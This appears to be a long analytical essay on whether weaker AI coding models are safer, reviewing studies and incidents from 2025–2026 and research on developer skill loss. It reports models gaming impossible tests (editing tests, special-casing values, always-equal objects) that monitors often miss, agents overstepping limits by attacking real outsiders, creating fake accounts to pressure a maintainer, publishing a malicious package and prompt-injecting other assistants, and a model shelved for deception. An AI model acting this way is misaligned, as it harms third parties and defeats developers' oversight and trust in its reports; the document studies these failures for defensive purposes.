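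Commenting on the paper for Science Media Centre Spain, researcher Andreas Kaltenbrunner noted that the larger models did better on difficult tasks but became less reliable on simpler ones. People have the least reason to check the simple tasks. In the AlphaGalileo press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, Schellaert rejects human supervision as a solution, because people rely on models too much and fail to recognise wrong results at different levels of difficulty.

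This conclusion is too strong for programming. The questions in the *Nature* paper were not coding tasks, and a developer can test code by running it, which isn't possible with an answer about geography. Zhou and colleagues later collected similar examples from newer systems, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they describe these as anecdotal, and both models are now old. The result also gives little reason to choose today's smaller models. The models that often declined to answer were early ones with less training of this kind, while Hallie's guidance describes current smaller models that are sometimes "confidently wrong".

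### Passing tests without solving the problem

Tests expose a failure only if the model can't get round them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often coding models get round tests. It took tasks from two established benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written requirements, so any program that passed must have violated those requirements. In one task, a function had to count certain whole numbers between 10 and 20. The right answer was 2, but the altered test expected 3. The instructions told the models to leave the tests alone and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one.

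GPT-5 had the best results of the eight models on the ordinary tasks. On real software projects with many files, it cheated to pass the impossible tests in 76% of tasks when one expected value was wrong, and in 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, it did so in only 2.9%. The more capable models generally cheated more often on the larger projects, while GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, seldom did. This is the strongest evidence that greater capability can hide failures that would otherwise be visible.

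The pattern has exceptions. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 were more capable than the older Sonnet 3.7 but cheated less. A developer who switched back to Sonnet 3.7 to get more visible failures would have gotten more cheating instead.

Some ways of cheating are much easier to see than others. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, mostly edited the tests. A reviewer who looks at the list of changed files will notice this, even without understanding the code. GPT-5 and another OpenAI model, o3, used a wider range of methods. If a test wrongly required 7 to be classed as not prime, a model could add one line to the program that made 7 an exception. It could also count the test's calls to a function and change the answer on the second call, or return an object that compared as equal to anything. These methods leave the test file unchanged, so a reviewer has to understand the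 program to find them.

Other language models had similar trouble when Zhong and colleagues used them as monitors. The monitors detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% in the larger projects.

The 76% figure comes from tasks that no legitimate solution could pass, so it does not measure how often GPT-5 uses such tricks in ordinary work, where most tests are correct. The results also depended heavily on the set-up. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases under a loose instruction and 1% under the strictest one. In the larger projects, letting it hand a faulty task to a person cut the rate from 54% to 9%, although the same option did much less for Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating but also made the models worse at ordinary tasks. Allowing repeated attempts, which are normal for a coding agent,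 raised the average rate from 33% to 38%.

Those models date from 2025. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes similar behaviour in GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two strongest models available in late 2026. Mowshowitz finds it very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, but poor at working out what the user wanted. One possible reason is that training rewards models for finishing long tasks but rarely penalises bad code. This is the judgement of a commentator who writes a long-running AI newsletter, and it gives no rate to compare with GPT-5's, but it suggests that greater capability has not removed the problem.

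Some of a strong model's mistakes may be easier to expose than these results imply. *The Hot Mess of AI* examined whether models fail consistently or incoherently, that is, unpredictably. All the frontier models it measured became more incoherent as they reasoned and acted for longer, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. A developer can find a mistake that varies between attempts by running the same task twice and comparing the results, but this wouldn't expose a consistent misreading of the requirements, which would appear in both. The effect of size also varied between tasks, so the paper doesn't establish that stronger coding models generally make mistakes that a second run would reveal.

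### The cost of false alarms

In August 2026, a Go developer described having to go back to weaker models. The developer had become used to models from late 2025 and 2026, which could write whole features. The employer then restricted staff to an in-house tool that chose among older models, the best of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The developer stopped relying on these models for code review after they reported seven faults, none of them real. One supposed fault was a crash when a certain value was missing, but the lines just above already returned an error in that case. The developer could dismiss that report at a glance, but others were plausible enough to need some investigation. Colleagues also posted the models' findings on each other's proposed changes, which left the person who had written the code to disprove them. When writing code, the models rewrote working loops to avoid a problem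 that no longer existed in the project's version of Go.

This developer now checks the models' work line by line, as the argument for weaker models predicts. But much of the extra attention goes into disproving false claims, the models slow the work down, and the developer can safely use them only for small, specific changes. This is one person's account of seven findings, and the tool didn't show which model had produced them, so some may have come from models much weaker than Sonnet 4.5. Even so, the account shows that the third premise doesn't cover false alarms, which attract attention but aren't always easy to recognise as false, especially for someone who doesn't know the system.

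### Three model tiers reviewing the same code

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared current tiers by having Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each review the same 90 changes that coding agents had made to Django, a framework for building websites. Every change had passed its original tests. Shen and colleagues classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using stricter tests and a later recheck of the labels. The models could read the code and run their own tests, but had no internet access and could not see the stricter tests.

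The table gives the results at three effort settings. A review that produced no usable verdict counts as a rejection.

| Reviewer and effort | Wrong changes accepted, out of 55 | Correct changes rejected, out of 35 | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 | 2 | $0.044 |
| Opus, medium | 26 | 2 | $0.095 |
| Opus, high | 25 | 2 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 | 2 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 | 3 | $0.027 |
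| Sonnet, high | 27 | 3 | $0.047 |
| Haiku, low | 43 | 2 | $0.002 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 | 7 | $0.004 |
| Haiku, high | 28 | 4 | $0.008 |

At high effort, the best model caught only three more wrong changes than the worst. Effort mattered more than tier, since Haiku at high effort caught nine more wrong changes than Opus at low effort, for less than a fifth of the cost. In an exploratory analysis, the change under review explained 56% of the variation in what the reviewers caught, while the model and effort setting together explained 5%. Most defects were therefore easy for all three models or hard for all three. This suggests that how easily a mistake is caught depends mostly on the mistake itself, though these reviewers were models, and people might differ more.

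To a developer who has to read the reviews, wrongly rejected correct changes matter as much as missed mistakes. In the public data from which Shen and colleagues drew their sample, about one in six Django changes that passed the original tests failed the stricter ones. For every 100 changes that passed the original tests, the rates in the table imply that Opus at high effort would reject about 14, nine of them justifiably. Haiku at high effort would reject about 18, eight of them justifiably. At medium effort, Haiku would reject about 23, and 17 of those would be false alarms.

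These figures are rough because the sample had only 35 correct changes. Opus wrongly rejected two of them at high effort, and Haiku wrongly rejected four. By a standard calculation, the true rate could plausibly be 2% to 19% for Opus and 5% to 26% for Haiku. The results are consistent with the Go developer's experience that weaker models raise more false alarms, but they don't establish that pattern.

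The false alarms were also of a different kind. Shen and colleagues had language models classify all 27 across the nine settings. Eighteen pointed to a real defect that Django's official solution shared, and only one described a defect that didn't occur. Current smaller models may be overly strict reviewers but not invent faults the way the Go developer's tool did.

The classification of wrong changes is uncertain too. A model examined the 55 wrong changes and judged that the original request clearly required the behaviour checked by the stricter test in only six cases. It judged that the request did not require this behaviour in 32 cases, and most of the rest were unclear. Some of the changes counted as wrongly accepted may therefore have been acceptable. Among the six clear cases, Opus and Sonnet each missed one at high effort and Haiku missed two, but six cases are too few to rank the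 models.

Reviewers often noticed a defect and accepted the change anyway. Of 290 acceptances of wrong changes, 111 came with comments that described the defect. Haiku at high effort described the defect in 16 of the 28 wrong changes it accepted. A developer who reads the comments as well as the verdict would find more defects, and the gain would be largest with the smallest model.

Haiku was also useful as an additional reviewer, which supports using a weaker model alongside a strong one but not in place of it. At high effort, Haiku rejected 22 of the 29 wrong changes that Opus rejected at medium effort, plus five that Opus had accepted. Using both would have stopped 34 of the 55 wrong changes, compared with 29 for Opus alone, and added about 8% to the cost of the Opus reviews. The developer would also have to deal with both models' false alarms.

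A frontier model may also find bugs that models slightly behind it miss. *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5* reports that Fable 5 found a bug in WebRTC, a technology for live audio and video in web browsers, that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both missed. The bug came from an unnoticed change in behaviour. This is a single report, but developers most need help with subtle faults like this one.

### Hidden mistakes in frontier work

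The strongest models still make enough mistakes to need checking. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks included designing graphics and writing short research articles, and staff judged the results by the standard they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

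Two of the failures differed greatly in how easy they were to notice. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crammed with information to be clear, and anyone who looked at it could see the problem. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who didn't ask why the answers were missing would have mistaken the set-up error for a real result.

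A much weaker model might not have completed the experiment, and nobody would have been misled. This is the advantage the third premise claims. But the chart came from an equally high-scoring model, so strong models make obvious mistakes too.

In November, Hong again found that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included the next versions of both leaders, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A high benchmark score therefore doesn't mean a model's work can go unchecked.

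The amount of checking needed also depends on the task. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. Using a weaker model for such a task would only add more mistakes to correct.

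### Where a weaker model's mistakes are easier to see

Weaker models fail in obvious ways more often, but this helps a developer only if obvious failures replace hidden ones. There is little sign of this on tasks that both models can do. The stronger model will normally make fewer mistakes of every kind, and the reviews of Django changes suggest that hidden defects are hard to find whichever model reviews the code.

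On harder tasks, the comparison is closer. In the public data that Shen and colleagues used, 18.6% of changes that passed the original tests failed the stricter ones. Suppose this share is the same for every agent, and that out of 100 tasks, a weaker agent passes the original tests in 40 and a stronger one in 80. The weaker agent then leaves about 7 silent defects and the stronger one about 15, but the weaker agent also fails openly in 40 tasks that the stronger one appears to have solved.

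If the developer does those 40 tasks by hand and introduces a silent defect in fewer than 18.6% of them, the weaker agent leads to fewer defects overall. Otherwise the stronger agent is safer. An expert working on familiar code may well do better than 18.6%, but a beginner probably won't. The threshold would be lower if the stricter tests required more than the original requests, as they often seem to have here, or if a stronger agent's passing changes were more reliable than a weaker one's.

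Security flaws are no easier to notice in a weaker model's code. A query that lets an attacker read customer records works normally for ordinary users, whichever model wrote it. A security scanner can find the pattern in either model's code, but if the weaker model writes more insecure code, the developer has more flaws to find. Checking package names also catches invented packages equally well for both models.

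False alarms are probably more common with weaker models, and they take time a developer could spend looking for real faults. The third premise is therefore most plausible for hard tasks where the weaker model fails obviously and the developer can do the work well by hand.

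## Unrequested actions by coding agents

The harm discussed so far comes from faulty code that a developer accepted. A coding agent can also do harm before anybody reviews its work, because it runs commands with whatever access the developer has given it. A faulty script that would delete customer records does nothing until somebody runs it, but if an agent runs the delete command itself, the records are gone by the time it reports back. For actions like this, the detection rate in the expected-harm formula is the share that somebody stops before they run.

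The damage an agent can do depends on what it can access. An agent that can write to files can overwrite them. Credentials, such as a database password or a cloud account key, let it act on other systems as the developer. A network connection lets it affect strangers and also brings text written by strangers into the model's input.

A coding agent may take unrequested actions because it misunderstands its instructions, because it goes beyond the task in order to finish it (overreach), or because it obeys hostile text that somebody has placed in a file or web page (prompt injection). Greater capability affects each of these differently.

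### Misunderstood instructions

The Replit agent that deleted a database during a freeze still had the access to make changes. In a more recent case, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 on a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's computer. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In four separate runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a similar name, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

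Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the names matched and it could reach the company's systems from the exercise network. It almost never questioned this assumption. Programmers can lead an agent into the same mistake outside a hacking exercise, for example by giving the test and live databases nearly identical names and giving it access to both.

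Anthropic later replayed parts of these runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. This is consistent with the model having misunderstood what it was allowed to do. The original instructions had not specified which systems were off limits.

Stronger models should misread instructions less often, but they still misread some. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, a frontier model from Anthropic, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model tested by METR could solve, but it still occasionally misinterpreted nuanced instructions on difficult tasks.

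Stronger models also work for longer before a developer checks on them. Suppose a smaller model runs a destructive command by mistake once in 10,000 actions, and a frontier model once in 100,000. The chance of such a mistake is about 0.1% if the smaller model takes 12 actions before returning to the developer, and about 2% if the frontier model takes 2,000. The frontier model is still ten times safer per action, and it may have done far more work. But the developer takes a larger risk each time they hand over the longer job, and could reduce that risk by splitting the job up and keeping the same model.

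### Going beyond the task

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

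In a more damaging incident during Anthropic's testing, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the UK incident was also a misunderstanding. Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking simulated. The researchers replayed the run from just before the attack, using simulated tools so that nothing could reach the real internet. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise.

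After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, but after 16 edits it still attacked in every replay. The researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. A developer would normally put such a prohibition in the instructions, where it might work better.

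Better information had changed Opus 4.7's behaviour, but it mostly changed what Mythos 5 said rather than what it did. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model's stated reasons favoured whatever conclusion let it continue the task. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI assistants, though many human programmers keep such files. When asked whether the maintainer was real, every model shown in the comparison gave some invalid reasons like this one, but Mythos 5 gave more than any other, including less capable Anthropic models. Greater capability had therefore not made its reasoning about its own limits more reliable.

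### Attack rates across eight models

The researchers also built 100 simulated exercises to measure how common this behaviour was. Each gave the model a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise and, when it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning. The reasons were often mixed, so that column is only a rough guide.

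| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
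| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

OpenAI's models attacked more often as they became more capable. Anthropic's models did too, up to Mythos 5, although Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for text and might have attacked more in longer runs. The last three models in the table, which Anthropic released after Mythos 5, almost never attacked.

This matters to a developer who chooses a weaker model by going back to an older release. In these exercises, going back from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-5.5 would have eliminated the attacks, but going back from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5 would have made them 200 times as frequent. A model's tendency to overreach evidently depends on its training as well as its capability. Anthropic found that adding training exercises on acceptable behaviour reduced biased reasoning in a separate test, which may explain part of Mythos 5.1's improvement.

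The improvement may be smaller than it looks. The newer Claude models more often recognised that the exercise was a test of their behaviour, and models that recognise this generally don't attack. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the decline comes from better behaviour rather than better recognition of tests. Anthropic's own simulation of a similar exercise also found a decline, but the remaining rate was much higher than the 1% in Järviniemi and colleagues' tests. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

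Simulation can also distort results in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning made-up results. It might behave differently if it treated the results as real, although its attacks were outside its instructions either way.

### What OpenAI reported

In its safety overview, OpenAI reports from its own tests that GPT-6 Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In the British exercises, however, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. Both findings can be true, because OpenAI was summarising many kinds of test while the institute examined one kind of situation, in which the permitted route had already failed. Both probably matter to developers, since an agent that respects limits on average may still break them when it is stuck. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document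 published with the model, warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026, but confirmed in September that it would not. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). The model had been expected to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

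That combination is evidence against the assumption that a better agent is a safer one. A model that checks back less often needs less attention, which customers want, but it also gives them fewer chances to stop it. The shelving is only one case, however, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within two months, so greater capability did not rule out a release. The shelving also suggests that a company can stop a badly behaved model through testing, before developers have to choose whether to use it.

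Pre-release tests don't always warn of this behavior. Anthropic's earlier system cards described milder overreach, such as Claude Mythos Preview searching for users' credentials, but the company says its tests did not reveal how severe the problem was in Mythos 5.

### When a model is too weak to do harm

Two models in the table never tried to deliver malicious code, possibly for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack was out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mainly reasoned that it would run into practical obstacles. Limited ability therefore seems to have worked as a safeguard for GPT-5.5, which might attack in a situation where attacking was easier.

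Safety assessments of frontier models also rely partly on limited capability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its argument about misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) with the claim that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They also thought that the report's evidence fell well short of ruling out misalignment.

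METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication. It made no redactions, and METR says it did not change its conclusions while the company checked the review. The conclusion partly criticises Anthropic's methods, so the company's influence is unlikely to explain it.

This is the strongest support for weaker models in the evidence on agents. If outside experts trust a model mainly because it cannot do enough damage, a less capable model deserves more of that trust. However, METR was considering catastrophes, which would require a model to carry out a long and difficult plan without anybody stopping it. Deleting a database takes one command. Any model that can write code can write that command, and can run it if the developer has supplied the password.

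This safeguard also weakens over time. UK AISI estimated in mid-2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A developer who chooses the best open-weight model as a less dangerous option therefore gets close to the capability of a recent frontier model, at least on such tasks. Anthropic's report also lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies will change suddenly as models grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, this time from AI speeding up AI research, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

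### Hostile text in files and web pages

The model receives trusted instructions and untrusted text in the same request. Suppose someone comments on a public bug report, telling any AI assistant to post the project's passwords in a reply. An agent that reads the comment should treat this only as information about what the comment says. If the agent treats it as an instruction and has access to the passwords, it may publish them.

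The comment could come from another AI model. In the UK incident, Mythos 5 also tried to use prompt injection against other AI coding assistants. A developer who keeps using an older model may increasingly expose it to hostile text written by newer ones.

Greater capability could reduce or increase the risk from instructions planted in material the agent reads. A model that reads more carefully should be better at recognizing that a sentence on a web page did not come from the developer. But if hostile instructions do get through, a more capable agent can carry out more complicated ones. The attack rates in the British exercises don't show whether capability helps or hurts, because they measured what agents did on their own initiative, and a model that rarely overreaches might still be easy to trick. To choose a model on this basis, a developer needs to test directly how often each model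 obeys planted instructions when given the same access and safeguards.

Such a test has to allow for repeated attempts. Suppose a frontier model obeys 1% of hostile instructions and a smaller model obeys 5%. On a single attempt, the frontier model is one fifth as likely to obey. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63% for the frontier model and more than 99% for the smaller one. Neither model is safe enough to hold a password whose misuse would ruin the company, and swapping their rates would not change that.

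An agent without the password can't reveal it, however convincing the comment is. The developer can also use one agent without credentials to read public web pages, and give credentials only to another agent that works on files the team has checked. The developer can take both measures without knowing which model is harder to trick.

### Everyday supervised programming

Most of this evidence comes from models that had been asked to hack a computer while their usual cyber safeguards were off, a situation programmers seldom create. The runs in Anthropic's four known incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It searched about 481 million transcripts from its own testing and training for more cases and found none as severe. This suggests serious attacks on outsiders are very rare, but models had internet access in few of those transcripts.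 The search also would not have counted an agent that only deleted its own user's files.

Blocked tasks are common in ordinary work. An agent may have to fix a failing release without permission to change the setting that causes the failure, or make a test pass when the test itself is wrong. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model in the incidents Anthropic reported, broke into other organisations' systems after it could not abort its task. Unclear limits can also contribute to unrequested actions. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, which took two unsanctioned actions in the UK exercise, had a list of permitted networks but no explicit rules about using the open internet.

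GPT-5 cheated much less on impossible programming tasks when it could hand them to a person. A supervising developer who answers questions gives an agent the same option at any point in the work. This works with both strong and weak models, provided that the agent stops and asks.

The supervisor shouldn't rely too much on the agent's own account of why an action is acceptable. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the UK incident with seven models. All except Opus 5.5, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1, often attacked in situations where, if asked separately, they would say that attacking would harm real people. In Anthropic's tests, fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw one piece of evidence at a time were also much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 was during its task. Before approving a risky command, a developer could therefore describe it to a new session of the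 same model, without the history of failed attempts, and ask what the command would affect. The answer may still be wrong, so the developer should also check the name of the database.

Approval protects users only if they leave it on, and Anthropic's usage data showed that experienced Claude Code users often turn it off. Their protection therefore has to come mainly from limiting what the agent can access. If an agent can change only a copy of the database, its mistakes won't destroy the original, and permission settings can enforce the same kind of limit elsewhere.

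With those limits in place, unrequested actions are little reason to prefer a weaker model for supervised programming. The remaining harm is mostly faulty code, where the model's accuracy and the quality of the review matter more. Without those limits, a weaker model is less likely to manage an elaborate attack on a stranger, but at least as likely to delete the wrong database by mistake.

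## What delegation does to a developer's skill

Once a team has limited what an agent can access, the developer's review is the main protection against faulty code. The fourth premise of the argument for weaker models is that delegating work to a model erodes the skill needed for review. If it does, a developer could choose the right model for today's error rates and still catch far fewer mistakes in two years.

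### The skills that checking needs

Developers write code to meet a requirement, read existing code to work out what it does, and debug it to find out why it fails. They also need to understand the particular system they work on, for example that it stores refunds as negative charges and that the accounts department's monthly report depends on them. Experienced developers take the first three skills to a new job, but they have to learn the new employer's system from scratch.

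Checking delegated code relies most on reading, debugging and knowledge of the system. A developer who reads well will notice `total > 50` where the rule is £50 or more. A developer will notice that a billing function ignores refunds only if they know that refunds exist and think to test one.

Writing code matters less directly, but it may be how people acquire the other skills. Someone who writes a function by hand has to decide what it should do in each case, and usually has to fix several mistakes along the way. A developer who delegates the writing but intends to keep checking the code may therefore lose practice at making these decisions and fixing mistakes.

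Delegating work to a model may keep a developer from learning something new, or may cause them to forget something they already know. Most of the experiments are about the first kind of harm.

### Learning an unfamiliar library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the complete solution if asked. Everyone could search the web and was told to finish as fast as possible within 35 minutes. They then took a quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of the quiz because a model or a web search can easily correct syntax errors.

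The paper reports that the AI group scored 17% lower on a 27-point quiz. The difference was 4.15 points, or about 15 percentage points, and is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). An effect of this size would put the average AI user at about the 23rd percentile of the group without AI. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. People learned how Trio works by fixing some of these errors. For example, Python warns when a program creates an operation but never waits for it to run, and fixing this requires understanding how Trio schedules operations. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI became better at debugging by working through such errors alone.

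More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although *AI assistance coding skills*, Anthropic's summary of the experiment, describes them as mostly junior. The group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so long experience evidently doesn't remove the effect when the material is new.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the participants' screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups. Participants who worked without AI averaged about 65%.

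| How people used the assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 22 | 35% |
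| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

These scores suggest that people can use an assistant without learning less, but the participants chose how to use it. Those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or better prepared, and might have scored well anyway. Those who kept asking for help with debugging were also the slowest, so they may have found the tasks hardest. With only two to seven people in each group, one or two unusual participants could change an average considerably.

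Even so, the lowest score is a problem for advocates of weaker models, who often recommend them for help with debugging. If the pattern is real, a developer who pastes each error message back into the model gets little practice at debugging, even though the model fails often.

Participants who retyped the assistant's code took about as long as people without AI, but they did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it. Copying a model's code by hand, as antirez advised in 2025, doesn't seem to be enough to make people think about it.

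Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that people learn less from a task when a model does it, but doubts that this alone shows they learn less overall. Goedecke calculates that the AI users were 25% faster when the people who retyped code are excluded. A developer who learns only 75% as much from each task might still learn as much overall by completing a third more tasks. Goedecke doesn't know whether this happens in practice and suspects that nothing replaces working through code by hand. The extra tasks would also have to teach something new, and shallow work on several parts of a system may not teach a developer enough to debug any one of them.

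The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants took the quiz immediately afterwards. They earned a flat $150 and had no reason to expect to use Trio again, so they may have asked fewer questions than people who would have to maintain the code. However, Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further, because agents require even less of the user than a chat window does.

### When an assistant improves learning

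In another experiment, access to AI helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an analytical essay about it under supervision, with or without ordinary AI tools. On a test immediately afterward, which everyone took without AI, students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. The gain was still there on a second test without AI a week later.

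*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an experiment with 211 participants in which the gains were concentrated among those who asked the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had it generate text lost their gains once they could no longer use it. Shen and Tamkin found the same contrast, and both results have the same weakness, because participants chose how to use the assistant. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* describes a second trial, which found a similar average gain of 0.23 standard deviations among 334 students preparing for an economics test.

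The studies may have found opposite results because the assistant replaced different kinds of work. In a March draft, Contractor and Reyes attributed part of the benefit to students spending less time writing and more time looking for information. The students were tested on the topic, so the assistant took over some of the work that mattered less for the test. The programmers learning Trio were quizzed on skills they would have practiced by writing and fixing the code themselves. By this reasoning, a developer who is studying how a payment system works loses little by having a model write routine configuration files, and loses more by having it design the system.

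An assistant that gives away answers can reduce learning outside programming too. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave 354 people fraction problems. More than half of the participants had GPT-5 for the first 12 problems and lost it without warning for the last three. Across all the paper's trials, which had 1,222 participants, people who had used AI did worse without it, particularly if they had asked for solutions instead of hints. Some may have given up because they were annoyed at losing the assistant. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that results like these don't by themselves establish a lasting loss of skill.

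### Understanding code written with a model

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested whether developers understand their own programs, which a quiz about a library doesn't measure. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java function by hand and another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then secretly put four or five bugs into each of these programs and into a program they had prepared for the third description, and asked the participants to find the bugs without running the code.

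Participants found 88.5% of the bugs in code they had written by hand, 80% in code they had written with the assistant and 66.9% in code they had never seen. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, Oertel and colleagues estimate that finding a bug took 33 seconds in handwritten code, 42 in assisted code and 87 in unfamiliar code. Working with a model therefore left people with a partial understanding of the code, but a much better one than they had of unfamiliar code.

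The assistant also cut the time its users took to write the function from nearly 25 minutes to about 14.5, and they spent only half a minute longer looking for bugs. But they missed 20% of the bugs, compared with 11.5% when they had written the code themselves. If people missed real mistakes at these rates, code written with a model would need to start with over 40% fewer mistakes to have the same number left after review.

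These results may not apply to real mistakes, because the researchers added the bugs to working programs. Someone who remembers the original can notice that a line has changed, and participants said they found 59% of the bugs in their own code this way, compared with 34% in the code written with the assistant. Real mistakes are usually in the code from the start, and an author who misread the requirement may remember the faulty line and think it correct. The functions were also very short, and several participants expected the difference in understanding to grow with program size.

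Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, measured memory more directly. They gave 55 computer science students three beginner's tasks in C, with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. The students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the tasks, compared with 69% for the others. In a quiz about the tasks and their own code immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the web search group 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%, so both groups forgot at about the same rate and the ChatGPT group had taken in less to begin with. Just after finishing, 85% of the students without ChatGPT could accurately recall a single line of their own program, compared with 48% of those with it.

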